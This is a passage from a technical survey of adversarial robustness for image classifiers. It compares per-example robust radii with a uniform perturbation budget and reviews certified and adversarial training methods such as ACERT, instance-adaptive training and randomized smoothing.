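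A radius of 0.05 removes the conflict but is too small for the inputs on the right. A boundary at 2.06 would satisfy it but give the input 2 a robust radius of only 0.06, whereas a boundary at 3 would give that input a radius of 1. Separate radii of 0.1, 0.1, 1 and 1 avoid both problems. Boundaries at 0.1 and 3 satisfy all four radii and label every input correctly.

The average radius is a poor guide here because it is higher for the classifier that is wrong at 0. That classifier has robust radii of 0, 2.8, 1 and 1, which average 1.2, while the classifier that is right everywhere averages 0.55.

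### The largest neighbourhood that keeps the label

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, turn this example into a general target. They start from the Bayes optimal classifier, which outputs the more probable label for each input that can occur and so has the highest possible accuracy. It is undefined for inputs that never occur, and an attacker may well produce one of those. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri extend it by giving such an input the label of the nearest input that can occur. Let μ⁺ be the set of possible inputs whose more probable label is +, μ⁻ the set whose more probable label is −, and ρ the distance. For an input x in μ⁺, the classifier should then keep its label throughout the region

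V(x) = {x′ : ρ(x, x′) < ρ(x′, μ⁻)},

which contains every point closer to x than to any input of the other class. These regions need not be balls. In the example, the region around 0.2 runs from 0.1 to 2.1, so it extends 0.1 to the left and 1.9 to the right. A single radius for that input has to stop at 0.1 and gives up the rest.

Two theorems justify this choice. First, the extended classifier keeps its label throughout V(x) at every input x where one label is more probable, so requiring this robustness does not reduce accuracy. Second, no classifier with the same accuracy can have a strictly larger region around every input. It can enlarge the regions around some inputs only by shrinking those around others. For example, moving the boundary from 3 to 3.5 enlarges the region around the input 2 but shrinks the region around the input 4.

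With enough data, some simple methods approach this target without using any radius. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among the k closest training examples, does so if k grows faster than log n but more slowly than n, where n is the number of training examples. For accuracy alone, k can grow more slowly than log n. Robustness needs a larger k because the classifier must be right throughout a region, not just at typical inputs.

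But computing V(x) requires knowing every input that can occur. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri acknowledge that this is impossible in practice, and they test their theory on artificial data for which they know V(x).

### A robust loss with a radius for each point

*Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2022) proposes a loss that can be estimated from a sample. The usual robust loss counts an error whenever some point within a fixed radius r of x gets the wrong label. An earlier workshop version of the paper, *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021), replaces r with a radius taken from much the same extended Bayes classifier. The adaptive loss is 1 if the classifier mislabels x or changes its label anywhere inside the largest ball around x on which the extended Bayes classifier's label is constant, and 0 otherwise.

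Since nobody knows the Bayes classifier for real data, Chowdhury and Urner substitute the labelled examples:

1. For each example, find the distance ρ to the nearest example with a different label.
2. Give the example a ball of radius c · ρ, where c is at most 1/2.
3. Count an error if the classifier gives any point in the ball a label other than the example's own.

When c is at most 1/2, balls with different labels cannot overlap, so the requirements never contradict each other. Checking every point in a ball is hard, so training can instead add random points from each ball to the data, with the example's label. Chowdhury and Urner prove that if each input has only one possible label, a classifier that copies the label of the single nearest example in this enlarged data still has error that falls towards zero as the amount of original data grows. But the amount of data required in the proof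 grows exponentially with the number of values in each input, so the theorem offers little assurance for images.

They also work out when a single radius is good enough. Let s be the share of inputs within distance r of the extended Bayes classifier's boundary. Training for the best robustness at r then lowers accuracy by at most s. If the close pair in the example made up 1% of all inputs instead of half, requiring a radius of 0.5 everywhere would lower accuracy by at most one percentage point. A slightly larger radius can be much worse on some data. If the data consists of two equally common inputs that have different labels and lie closer together than r, the accurate classifier has a robust loss of 100%. A classifier that gives both the same label has a robust loss of 50%, the best possible, but is wrong on half the inputs. The case for varying radii therefore depends on how many inputs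 lie close to another class.

### Small changes that alter the true label

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, take the correct label from people instead of from the data. People can label many images that would never appear in a data set. For an input x with label y, Tramèr and colleagues define

ε*(x) = the length of the smallest change that makes people assign x a class other than y.

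A classifier that keeps the same answer beyond ε*(x) in every direction must be wrong somewhere, because it gives the old label to an image that now shows something else. Tramèr and colleagues call such an image an invariance adversarial example. In the more familiar kind, the classifier's answer changes but the true label doesn't.

No radius around x prevents both errors, because a norm is only a crude measure of similarity. Tramèr and colleagues show two changes to a photograph of a goldfinch, both with an ℓ2 length of 19. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds noise that people cannot see. A classifier robust to every change of this length would have to call the pineapple a goldfinch. A smaller radius would allow errors on the image with invisible noise. A distance measure that matched human judgement would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing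 one is as hard as classification, because anyone who had it could label every image correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

To see whether this matters for existing defences, they searched for the closest image of a different digit to each of 100 MNIST test images, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it to build a changed image within an ℓ∞ budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

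| ℓ∞ budget | Successful, automated | Successful, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

A proof guaranteed that one network would keep the right answer on at least 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated images with changes within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but people often no longer considered the original label right after the image had been changed.

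More robust networks did worse. Among the successful automated changes with a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label in 33% of cases, while a network trained against attacks of that size never did. These budgets are large, though. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which networks had become robust to changes big enough for the test.

### The case for one budget

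An attacker who can shift every pixel by 8 steps can do so on every image. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) describes ε as the adversary's budget, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats it as a limit on what the attacker can do, whose suitable value depends on the task. On this view, giving a fragile input a small radius means accepting that an attack will succeed there. In the one-dimensional example, an attacker who can move inputs by 0.5 can turn 0 into 0.2, whatever radius the designer considers appropriate.

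This argument holds only if there is a real attacker. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who studies a set of attack rules for security reasons should give at least one realistic scenario where those rules apply. Few real attackers have to keep their changes within a norm bound. But *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* argues that a system that fails against norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks, so the norm is a useful minimum test even where no real attacker is limited by it.

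A common ε also makes systems comparable. If developers could choose their own radii, a weak system could score well because its developers set small radii for difficult images. Any per-image radii used for a comparison would have to come from the data and be the same for every system. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends plotting the share of inputs that stay correctly classified as the allowed change ε grows, which compares all systems on the same terms without having to pick one ε.

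The strongest evidence for a uniform budget comes from the distances between classes in the data. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from every training image in four data sets to the nearest training image of another class. If the smallest such distance is 2r, every training image can have a robust radius of r without conflict between classes.

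| Data set | Usual ε | Smallest distance between classes | Half of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, which contains images from some of ImageNet's classes, leave out a few duplicated or very noisy images. In every row, half the distance exceeds the usual ε, so no pair of these images is too close for the budgets researchers use, unlike the close pair in the one-dimensional example.

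Yang and colleagues also prove that such separation allows a classifier to be both perfectly accurate and robust. One such classifier outputs the class nearest to its input. An input from class y is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A change shorter than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the output stays the same. They conclude that robust networks lose accuracy because of the training methods, not the task.

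Their experiments support this diagnosis. A CIFAR-10 network trained against attacks withstood those of size ε = 0.031 on about 93% of its training images but only 44% of test images. If the classes were too close together at this budget, robust accuracy should have been low on the training images too. The network's clean test accuracy was 84%, compared with 94% for an ordinary network, so the trade-off between robustness and accuracy occurs in practice even though the measured distances do not require it.

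The proof covers all inputs that can occur, but the measurements cover only the images in the data sets, and Yang and colleagues say that rarer images might lie closer together. Even when a robust classifier exists, it may be impossible to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of tasks that each have a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. One learning algorithm reaches perfect ordinary accuracy on all of them, but every algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy, because the features that a robust classifier needs can't be identified from the training data.

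*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* instead traces the trade-off between robustness and accuracy to the usual definition of robust error, which rewards a network for keeping its output constant near an example. The paper argues for letting the output vary with the input. The distances between images cannot settle this disagreement, because they do not show what label a point between two images should have.

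### Images that people misread at the usual budget

The 8/255 budget common for CIFAR-10 rests on the assumption that no change within it alters the true label of an ordinary image. In the terms of Tramèr and colleagues, ε*(x) is above 8/255 for every such image. *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark that ranks defences, takes its budgets from earlier work, which chose them so that true labels should stay the same. An early argument for a uniform budget, recounted in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), relied only on the idea that a change smaller than the precision of a pixel, 1/255, cannot alter the class.

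Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues tested the assumption in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). The network they used correctly classified 73.71% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images it misclassified. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did with high confidence. This rule made 727 images (28%) invalid. Most of the people made the same mistake as the network on 39% of the invalid images, often because the image now seemed to show another class. Most of the rest showed nothing clear.

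If people correctly labeled every attacked image that the network got right, their accuracy on the full set would be about 90%. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only three raters, all from the research team. Some of the images were also hard to label before the attack, though every rater did at least 21% worse on the attacked versions. But the attack searched for changes that would fool the network, not people, and nobody checked the 7,371 images where the attack failed. Some of these may have a perturbation within the budget that changes their correct label.

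Earlier tests may have missed the problem because the networks they attacked were not robust. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that perturbations guided by an ordinary network hardly changed people's judgements, while similarly small perturbations guided by a robust network changed them strongly. A uniform budget may therefore become a less reliable test as defences improve.

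Later evidence agrees but is less precise. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) corrects an attack that had exceeded its perturbation budget against a CIFAR-100 defence. Even within 8/255, the successful changes "not infrequently" altered what people saw, but the note gives no count. In the human trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people easily noticed attacks at 8/255 and often missed smaller ones. However, a person can notice that a picture of a horse has been altered and still see a horse, so these trials don't show that the attacks changed what people saw.

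The assumption clearly fails at larger budgets. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) finds that attacks at 32/255 change the true class of many CIFAR-10 images, while attacks at 16/255 visibly alter some images but not others. It therefore sets different goals for different perturbations within the same ball, so that the network's prediction changes when a person's would and otherwise stays the same.

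### Whether ε describes the attacker or the task

Part of the disagreement disappears once the attacker's limit and the task's limit have separate symbols. Let ε be the largest change the attacker can make and ε*(x) the smallest change that alters the true label. A classifier should give the right answer at every point the attacker can reach, which means keeping its label only as long as the label remains true. If the requirement has to be a ball, the largest one that never demands a wrong answer has radius

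r(x) = min(ε, ε*(x)).

Suppose the true label in the one-dimensional example changes halfway between the classes and the attacker can move inputs by up to 0.5. The radii are then 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5. Extending robustness to 1 on the right would do no harm, but the extra robustness would only protect against attacks that nobody can carry out. On the left, the label should not be held constant out to 0.5, whether one considers the attacker's power fixed or wants the radius to fit the task.

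The two views thus lead to different radii only where ε*(x) is below ε. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this applies to the 727 invalid images, about 7% of the test set. On MNIST at 0.4, the handmade changes suggest that it applies to most images. For the remaining images, a smaller training radius may still help a network that cannot learn the full one, which is a common reason for varying the radius in training. But that is a limit of the network, not of the task, so an evaluation should still use the attacker's full ε.

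Estimating ε*(x) is harder, because it depends on labels for images that are not in the data. The distance ρ to the nearest example of another class gives only an upper bound, since turning x into that example changes its label. Half of ρ, the largest radius in the adaptive loss of Chowdhury and Urner, prevents contradictions between examples but may still be too large. Yang and colleagues found that every MNIST test image is at least 0.812 from any training image of another digit, so half of ρ is at least 0.406. Yet people saw a new digit in 88% of the images that Tramèr and colleagues changed by hand while staying within 0.4 of the originals. On nearly all of these, a classifier following the rule with c = 1/2 would have had to give the wrong answer.

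The rule also fails on CIFAR-10, where half the distance from any test image to the nearest training image of another class is at least 0.11, or 28/255. The rule would therefore never assign a radius below the usual 8/255, so it could not single out the images that people misread when perturbed by that much. A smaller c would shrink all the radii, but nobody has shown that images with close neighbours in another class are the ones whose true label changes most easily.

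One could instead use a robust network to decide where the label changes, but the results of Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that this would usually fail. Their network was wrong on 2,629 attacked images, and 1,902 of these (72%) still showed the original class by their rule. If every change in the network's answer were treated as a change in the true label, these 1,902 errors would be counted as correct. Human labels can separate real label changes from network errors, and three people were enough to do this for one test set and one network. But the attacked images depend on the network, so using human labels to set training radii would require new labels as the network changes.

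## Training with a separate radius for each example

No human labels give the right radius for each training image, so researchers take the radii from the network as it trains. An example that the network already classifies stably over a large distance gets a large radius, a fragile example gets a small one, and these radii change as the network changes. Adaptive Certified Training (ACERT), from Nurlanov and colleagues, uses certified radii. Several older methods use attacks instead, so they give no proof of robustness.

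### The certified radius as a root

ACERT builds on interval bound propagation (IBP), which bounds each of the network's scores over all perturbations up to ε. For a training example x with label y, the certified margin is

R(x, ε) = (highest upper bound on any other label's score) − (lower bound on y's score).

If R is negative, no perturbation up to ε can change the label. A larger ε never narrows an interval, so R never falls as ε grows. It also changes without jumps. Nurlanov and colleagues prove both properties for feed-forward networks with common activation functions such as ReLU. The certified radius E(x) is then

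- zero if the network mislabels x, so that R is already positive at ε = 0
- the cap ε_max if R is still negative there
- otherwise the smallest ε at which R(x, ε) = 0.

The designer chooses the cap in advance. Nurlanov and colleagues use 0.4 for MNIST, 8.8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 1/255 for TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

Brent's method finds the root by narrowing an interval that has a negative R at one end and a positive R at the other. It estimates the root by fitting a line or curve through the points already computed, and halves the interval when the estimate is poor. Each estimate takes one IBP pass, which the software runs for a whole batch of images at once. Two to four iterations usually locate the root to within a millionth, and stopping after two produces a network that is almost as good.

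Training should now increase E(x), but E(x) has no formula that one could differentiate directly. The implicit function theorem gives its gradient anyway. With θ for the network's weights,

∂E/∂θ = −(∂R/∂θ) / (∂R/∂ε), where both derivatives are taken at ε = E(x).

The denominator is positive because R rises with ε. Any small change in the weights that lowers the margin at the current radius therefore also enlarges the radius, because lowering the curve of R where it crosses zero moves the crossing to the right. So training doesn't need to differentiate through the root search.

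ACERT lowers the margin indirectly, by minimizing the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, on the pessimistic scores from IBP training. It computes these scores at radius E(x) instead of a shared ε. As in IBP training, this loss has weight 1 − κ and the loss on the ordinary scores has weight κ. ACERT keeps κ fixed during a run, and training several networks with different values of κ gives a curve of accuracy against robustness.

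When E(x) lies strictly between zero and the cap, the correct label's pessimistic score equals its strongest rival's. With two labels, the pessimistic loss is then always ln 2, or about 0.69, whether the radius is 0.001 or 0.1. With a shared ε, by contrast, the loss usually grows the further an example's radius falls below ε. ACERT removes this extra pressure on fragile examples. When the model mislabels an example, the intervals shrink to single points and only the ordinary loss remains.

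ACERT also needs a warm-up, in which the cap rises from zero to ε_max over the first 20 of 100 passes through the data on MNIST, and over the first 80 of 200 on the other two datasets. Without this schedule, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 62% to 53%, and the average certified radius fell from 42% to 39% of the cap. Fixed-ε training depended even more on its own schedule, and its clean accuracy fell from 49% to 33% without it.

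### One training step

We can illustrate the whole procedure by adding one adjustable weight, w, to the two-neuron network from the introduction to IBP. The score for label A is ReLU(w(x₁ + x₂)), and the score for label B is ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The input is (0.6, 0.2), the correct label is A, w starts at 1, the cap is 0.3 and κ is 0.

1. IBP shows that A's score is at least w(0.8 − 2ε) and B's is at most 0.4 + 2ε. With w = 1, the margin is R(ε) = 4ε − 0.4.
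2. At the two ends, R(0) = −0.4 and R(0.3) = 0.8. A straight line between these points crosses zero at 0.1. Since R is itself a straight line here, the first guess is exact. The margin of a real network is curved and takes another guess or two.
3. At ε = 0.1 both pessimistic scores are 0.6, so the network gives each label a probability of 1/2 and the loss is 0.69.
4. A small increase in w raises A's pessimistic score by 0.6 times as much, so the slope of the loss is −0.5 × 0.6 = −0.3. With a learning rate of 0.5, w rises by 0.15 to 1.15.
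5. The margin is now R(ε) = 4.3ε − 0.52, and its root is 0.121.

One step has enlarged the certified radius from 0.1 to 0.121. The implicit-function formula gives a slope of 0.6/4 = 0.15, which predicts a radius of 0.1225. The two values differ slightly because the formula is exact only for very small steps.

### What ACERT gains

The baseline is FastIBP, a version of fixed-ε IBP training with a short schedule. Both methods train the same seven-layer network, and Nurlanov and colleagues verify the resulting networks with IBP. The table shows the average certified radius as a percentage of the cap, and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 1/255 for TinyImageNet.

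| Dataset | Training | κ | Clean accuracy | Average certified radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FastIBP | 0 | 97.6% | 94.7% | 93.1% |
| MNIST | ACERT | 0 | 98.4% | 95.0% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | FastIBP | 0 | 48.9% | 41.2% | 35.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | FastIBP | 0.8 | 62.8% | 40.7% | 23.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ACERT | 0 | 62.2% | 41.8% | 26.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ACERT | 0.25 | 64.6% | 41.2% | 24.4% |
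| TinyImageNet | FastIBP | 0 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 17.3% |
| TinyImageNet | FastIBP | 0.85 | 30.7% | 19.9% | 11.5% |
| TinyImageNet | ACERT | 0 | 32.7% | 21.4% | 12.4% |

The advantage is largest at high clean accuracy. Among CIFAR-10 networks with 75% clean accuracy, ACERT reaches an average radius of 18% of the cap (about 1.6/255), compared with 9% (about 0.8/255) for FastIBP. On TinyImageNet, at 38% clean accuracy, ACERT reaches 14% and FastIBP 7%, but the cap there is a single pixel step (1/255), so both radii are very small.

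Nurlanov and colleagues propose summarizing a network in one number, the accuracy-robustness tradeoff (ART) score, which is the square root of the product of clean accuracy and average certified radius. Dividing all radii by a different constant rescales every score equally, so the ranking does not change. On CIFAR-10, the best ACERT network scores 51.6, while FastIBP scores 44.9 with κ = 0 and 50.5 with κ = 0.8, which adds the ordinary loss to fixed-ε training. Adding the ordinary loss closes most of the gap to ACERT on CIFAR-10 and about half of it on TinyImageNet.

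The score can also rise while certified accuracy at large radii falls. On CIFAR-10, with κ = 0 for both methods, ACERT scores six points higher than FastIBP, but its certified accuracy at 8/255 is 26.6%, compared with 35.0% for FastIBP. FastIBP would therefore be the better choice against an attacker with that budget, but someone who needs a clean accuracy of about 62% would choose ACERT, which at that level certifies 26.6% of images against 23.7%.

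A faster variant skips the root search and gives misclassified examples a radius of zero and all others the current cap. It takes no longer than FastIBP and raises clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.9% to 54.4%, with a slightly larger average radius. Two iterations of root finding raise accuracy further, to 61.8%. This suggests that around two fifths of the accuracy gain comes just from no longer requiring robustness on examples the network gets wrong. The root search makes each training step about three times slower, but the total time on one graphics processor, including validation, grew only from 6.1 to 7.2 hours.

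### Later results at a fixed ε

Verifying every network with IBP puts some rival methods at a disadvantage. SABR, for instance, applies IBP during training only to a small box around an attacked image, so a tighter verifier is often needed to prove the trained network's robustness. Later comparisons use tighter verifiers and report certified accuracy at one ε instead of an average radius.

In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained six certified methods with more careful tuning and gave the verifier up to 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, plain IBP reached 48.5% clean and 35.3% certified accuracy. The best method, MTL-IBP, which mixes the loss on attacked images with the IBP loss, reached 54.3% and 35.4%. ACERT has higher clean accuracy (62.2%) but lower certified accuracy (26.6%), so neither method is better overall. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP beat ACERT on both measures,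 with 36.0% clean and 27.7% certified accuracy. The stronger verifier may explain part of the difference in certified accuracy, but not the difference in clean accuracy.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* compares whole curves instead of single networks, using 300 tuning trials per method on each task. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the older methods IBP and CROWN-IBP have the best certified accuracy in the high-accuracy part of the range, though all the methods are fairly close. IBP improves with more weight on the ordinary loss and with longer warm-up and ramp-up. The comparison does not include ACERT, whose published advantage is over a baseline with only κ tuned. That advantage is in the same high-accuracy region where tuning the other settings helps plain IBP, so it is unclear whether ACERT would still beat a fully tuned baseline.

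The same study tuned its methods once on the test images, as is common in this field, and once on separate validation images. Tuning on validation images gave worse curves in every case, so small advantages in published results may reflect the choice of settings. Per-example radii could still be added to newer methods, since *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that IBP remains at the core of all recent leading ones.

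### Adaptive radii without proofs

Adversarial training uses attacked images in place of computed bounds. At each step, an attack changes each image to increase the loss while staying within the budget, and the network trains on the changed images. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps in the direction that increases the loss and moves the image back into the budget whenever a step leaves it. Networks trained this way resist attacks but are hard to verify. In tests by Mao and colleagues, one such network withstood attacks at 2/255 on 72% of CIFAR-10 images, but the verifier did not prove robustness for any of the first ten images it tried.

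Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, store a radius εᵢ for each training image and update it on every pass through the data:

1. Attack the image with a slightly larger budget, εᵢ + γ. If the label holds, move towards the larger radius.
2. Otherwise attack with the old budget εᵢ. If the label holds, keep it.
3. If that attack succeeds too, move towards εᵢ − γ.
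4. Train on an image attacked with the new budget, or on the unchanged image if the network mislabels it.

On CIFAR-10, with a large network, clean accuracy rose from 86.9% to 91.3%, and accuracy under a 1,000-step attack at 8/255 rose from 44.8% to 46.5%. The tradeoff is clearer on ImageNet, where the baseline was trained at 16/255 and the attacks tried to produce a randomly chosen wrong label.

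| Attack budget | Fixed radius | Adaptive radii |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 62.7% |
| 4/255 | 50.9% | 61.5% |
| 8/255 | 49.1% | 54.6% |
| 12/255 | 44.7% | 39.9% |
| 16/255 | 35.8% | 22.7% |

As with ACERT, the adaptive network is better at small budgets and worse at the full one.

The method closest to ACERT is margin maximization, from *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018). It searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the network's label for an image, and trains the network at that point, on the decision boundary. By the same kind of implicit-function argument, lowering the loss there pushes the boundary away from the image. Images that the network misclassifies, or whose distance to the boundary already exceeds a cap, receive only the ordinary loss. Because the search is an attack, it finds only an upper bound on that distance, while ACERT uses a proved lower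 bound.

With its largest cap, 32/255, this method reached 84.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.2% under attack at 8/255. Ordinary adversarial training at 8/255 reached 85.1% and 46.5%. The adaptive network did better at larger attack budgets, with 18.9% against 12.3% at 16/255. It was also much less sensitive to its main setting, whereas adversarial training with a fixed ε of 24/255 fell to about 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing. But TRADES, a fixed-ε method that penalizes changes in the output, averaged higher over all budgets, 30.5% against 29.4%. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) counts both methods among the prominent margin-maximizing ones, so the benefit of enlarging margins need not come from per-example radii.

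In *CAT* (2020), Cheng, Lei and colleagues start every radius at zero and raise it by 0.005 whenever an attack with the larger budget fails, up to a cap of 8/255. They also soften the label as the radius grows, so that the network learns to be less certain. At the cap, about 31% of the target probability goes to a random mix of labels. They report 93.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 73.4% under a PGD attack at 8/255. The 73.4% almost certainly overstates robustness, because a different attack with the same budget reduced accuracy to 61.9%. A version with another loss had 71.7% accuracy under that second attack.

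In their ablation, neither adaptive radii nor softened labels significantly improved robust accuracy alone, but the combination did, which also casts doubt on the radii as the source of the gain. The more recent *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likewise adjusts the target labels while setting each image's perturbation budget by how the network's confidence in it ranks.

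### Giving fragile examples more weight

One can also draw the opposite conclusion from the fact that some examples are fragile. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) keeps one ε for all images but gives those near the boundary more influence. Its argument is that even large networks cannot fit all attacked images, so they should spend their capacity where the boundary needs work. If an image keeps its label for k of the K steps of an attack, one version of the weight on its loss is

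(1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2k/K))) / 2.

With λ = 0 and ten steps, an image that the network mislabels from the start has a weight of almost 1, one that it first mislabels after five steps has 0.5, and one that it still labels correctly after all ten has less than 0.0001. The method then rescales the weights within each batch. It weights all images equally for the first part of training, because distances from the boundary mean little before the network has learned anything.

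In the first results on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 52.0% to 57.8%, while clean accuracy fell by about one point. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) modified the attack by multiplying the network's scores by ten before computing the loss that guides it. This doesn't change which label the network predicts, but it restores gradients that had become too weak for the attack to follow. Accuracy under attack fell from 53.8% to 43.9%, below the 46.7% of ordinary adversarial training. Running the original attack for more steps had not exposed the problem. The method's inventors had acknowledged that it did not resist all attacks equally well.

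This failure shows only that this way of emphasizing fragile examples mostly made attacks harder to run, so other ways may still work. In randomized smoothing, *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) instead trains more often on easy examples, because they raise the average certified radius fastest. With its settings, training uses the easiest images about 1.6 times as often as the hardest.

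The methods therefore treat the same two groups of images quite differently:

| Method | Correctly labelled but fragile | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| ACERT | IBP loss at a small certified radius | Ordinary loss only |
| Instance-adaptive training | Attack with a small budget | Ordinary loss only |
| Margin maximization | Training at the nearest boundary point found | Ordinary loss only |
| Customized training (CAT) | Attack one step beyond the stored radius | Attack one step beyond the stored radius |
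| Geometry-aware reweighting | Attack with the full budget, large weight | Attack with the full budget, large weight |

### Why the certificate remains sound

None of these choices can make a later certificate false, because they affect only the weights, and certification comes after training. Certified training relies on this separation even when all examples share one radius. The training losses of SABR and MTL-IBP are not valid bounds on the worst-case loss, but the certificates are valid because a sound verifier computes them on the trained network.

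A radius from the training log is not a certificate, however. The weights have usually changed since ACERT computed it. The network also uses batch normalization, which during training rescales internal values according to the other images in the batch. The margin R also depends on the correct label, which is unknown for a new input. To certify a new input, one freezes the weights and the normalization, then computes the radius with the predicted label in place of y. For the attack-based methods, a stored radius shows only that one attack failed at one moment in training.

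### Examples that never gain robustness

In ACERT, every correctly classified example has a positive certified radius, however small, because the margin changes continuously. A radius of zero therefore means that the network misclassifies the example, except in exact ties. Such an example receives only the ordinary loss. Robust training on it starts only if ordinary training leads the network to classify it correctly, which makes its radius positive.

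Instance-adaptive training can also leave correctly labelled examples with radii that are too small. If an attack succeeds at the stored radius, the radius shrinks. The next pass trains against a weaker attack, which does less to move the decision boundary away from the example, so the radius may shrink again. Balaji and colleagues saw this at the start of training, when the network's predictions are random and most attacks succeed. They therefore trained with one shared radius for the first ten or so passes. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, leaving out this warm-up lowered accuracy under a 1,000-step attack from 41.2% to 38.1% but raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 89.6%, so clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

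Training with a shared ε can also neglect some examples. Ding and colleagues prove that when ε is larger than an example's distance from the boundary, adversarial training increases only an upper bound on that distance, so the distance itself may not grow. They also measured the distance for 500 random CIFAR-10 training images after every pass through the training data. At the end of fixed-ε training, 37.8% of the images were within an ℓ2 distance of 0.05 of the boundary, although ε was 2.5, compared with 20.4% after margin maximization. Adapting the radius reduced neglect here, probably because margin maximization always trained on points at the boundary and so kept pushing it away from the images.

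The hard images are also largely the same across methods. Of 10,000 MNIST test images, Mao and colleagues found 452 that none of six certified networks could certify at a radius of 0.3. If the networks had failed independently, the expected number would have been close to zero. Some examples are therefore likely to be persistently fragile with or without adaptation, and the question is whether adaptation increases their number.

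The average radius cannot answer this, because it can rise while every example at zero stays there. A training log should instead contain:

- for every example and every pass, whether the label was correct, the radius and the current cap
- the number of passes since each example last had a radius above some small threshold, such as 5% of the final cap
- the number of examples that crossed this threshold in each direction, in total and by class
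- for a fixed random sample of training and validation images, the distance found by a strong attack that plays no part in the training.

The current cap matters because small radii don't indicate fragility while the warm-up still limits every radius. The attack distances help distinguish fragile examples from those with loose bounds. A second run with a shared ε, on the same data and network, shows which images are certified at the target budget with the shared ε but not with adaptive radii.

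If many examples stay below the threshold after the warm-up, the first step is to inspect them, since some may have wrong labels and robustness there would be useless. For the rest, the options are to lengthen the warm-up or set a minimum training radius. The rule of Cheng and colleagues includes such a minimum because it always sets the attack one step beyond the stored radius. Even an image whose stored radius stays at zero is trained against perturbations of 0.005, or about 1.3/255.

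## Choosing the best noise level for each input, and why the simple guarantee fails

A training radius is used only during training, but randomized smoothing can also adapt to each input afterwards, because the same trained network can classify different inputs under different noise levels σ. An obvious rule is to choose the σ that gives each input the largest certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p). Published results with this rule are much better than with a fixed σ, but the formula doesn't prove these radii for a classifier that chooses σ this way.

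### Gradient ascent on the noise level

Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, treat the radius at a given input as a function of σ and climb it by gradient ascent. Counting votes would give no usable slope, since a tiny change in σ usually changes no vote. They use the network's class scores instead, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. Let E₁(σ) be the highest average score of any class over noisy copies of x, and E₂(σ) the second highest. The search tries to maximize

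R(σ) = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(E₁(σ)) − Φ⁻¹(E₂(σ))).

With two classes, E₂ is 1 − E₁ and the expression reduces to σΦ⁻¹(E₁), which has the same form as the usual radius.

The averages depend on noise whose distribution changes with σ, and a direct estimate of their slope would vary widely from one set of samples to the next. Alfarra and colleagues therefore use a change of variable called reparameterization, writing the noise as σz, where z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. For a fixed z, the noisy copy x + σz changes smoothly with σ, so software can differentiate the scores with respect to σ just as it does with respect to the network's weights. The full procedure for one image is as follows.

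1. Start from the σ used to train the network, which is 0.12, 0.25 or 0.5 on CIFAR-10.
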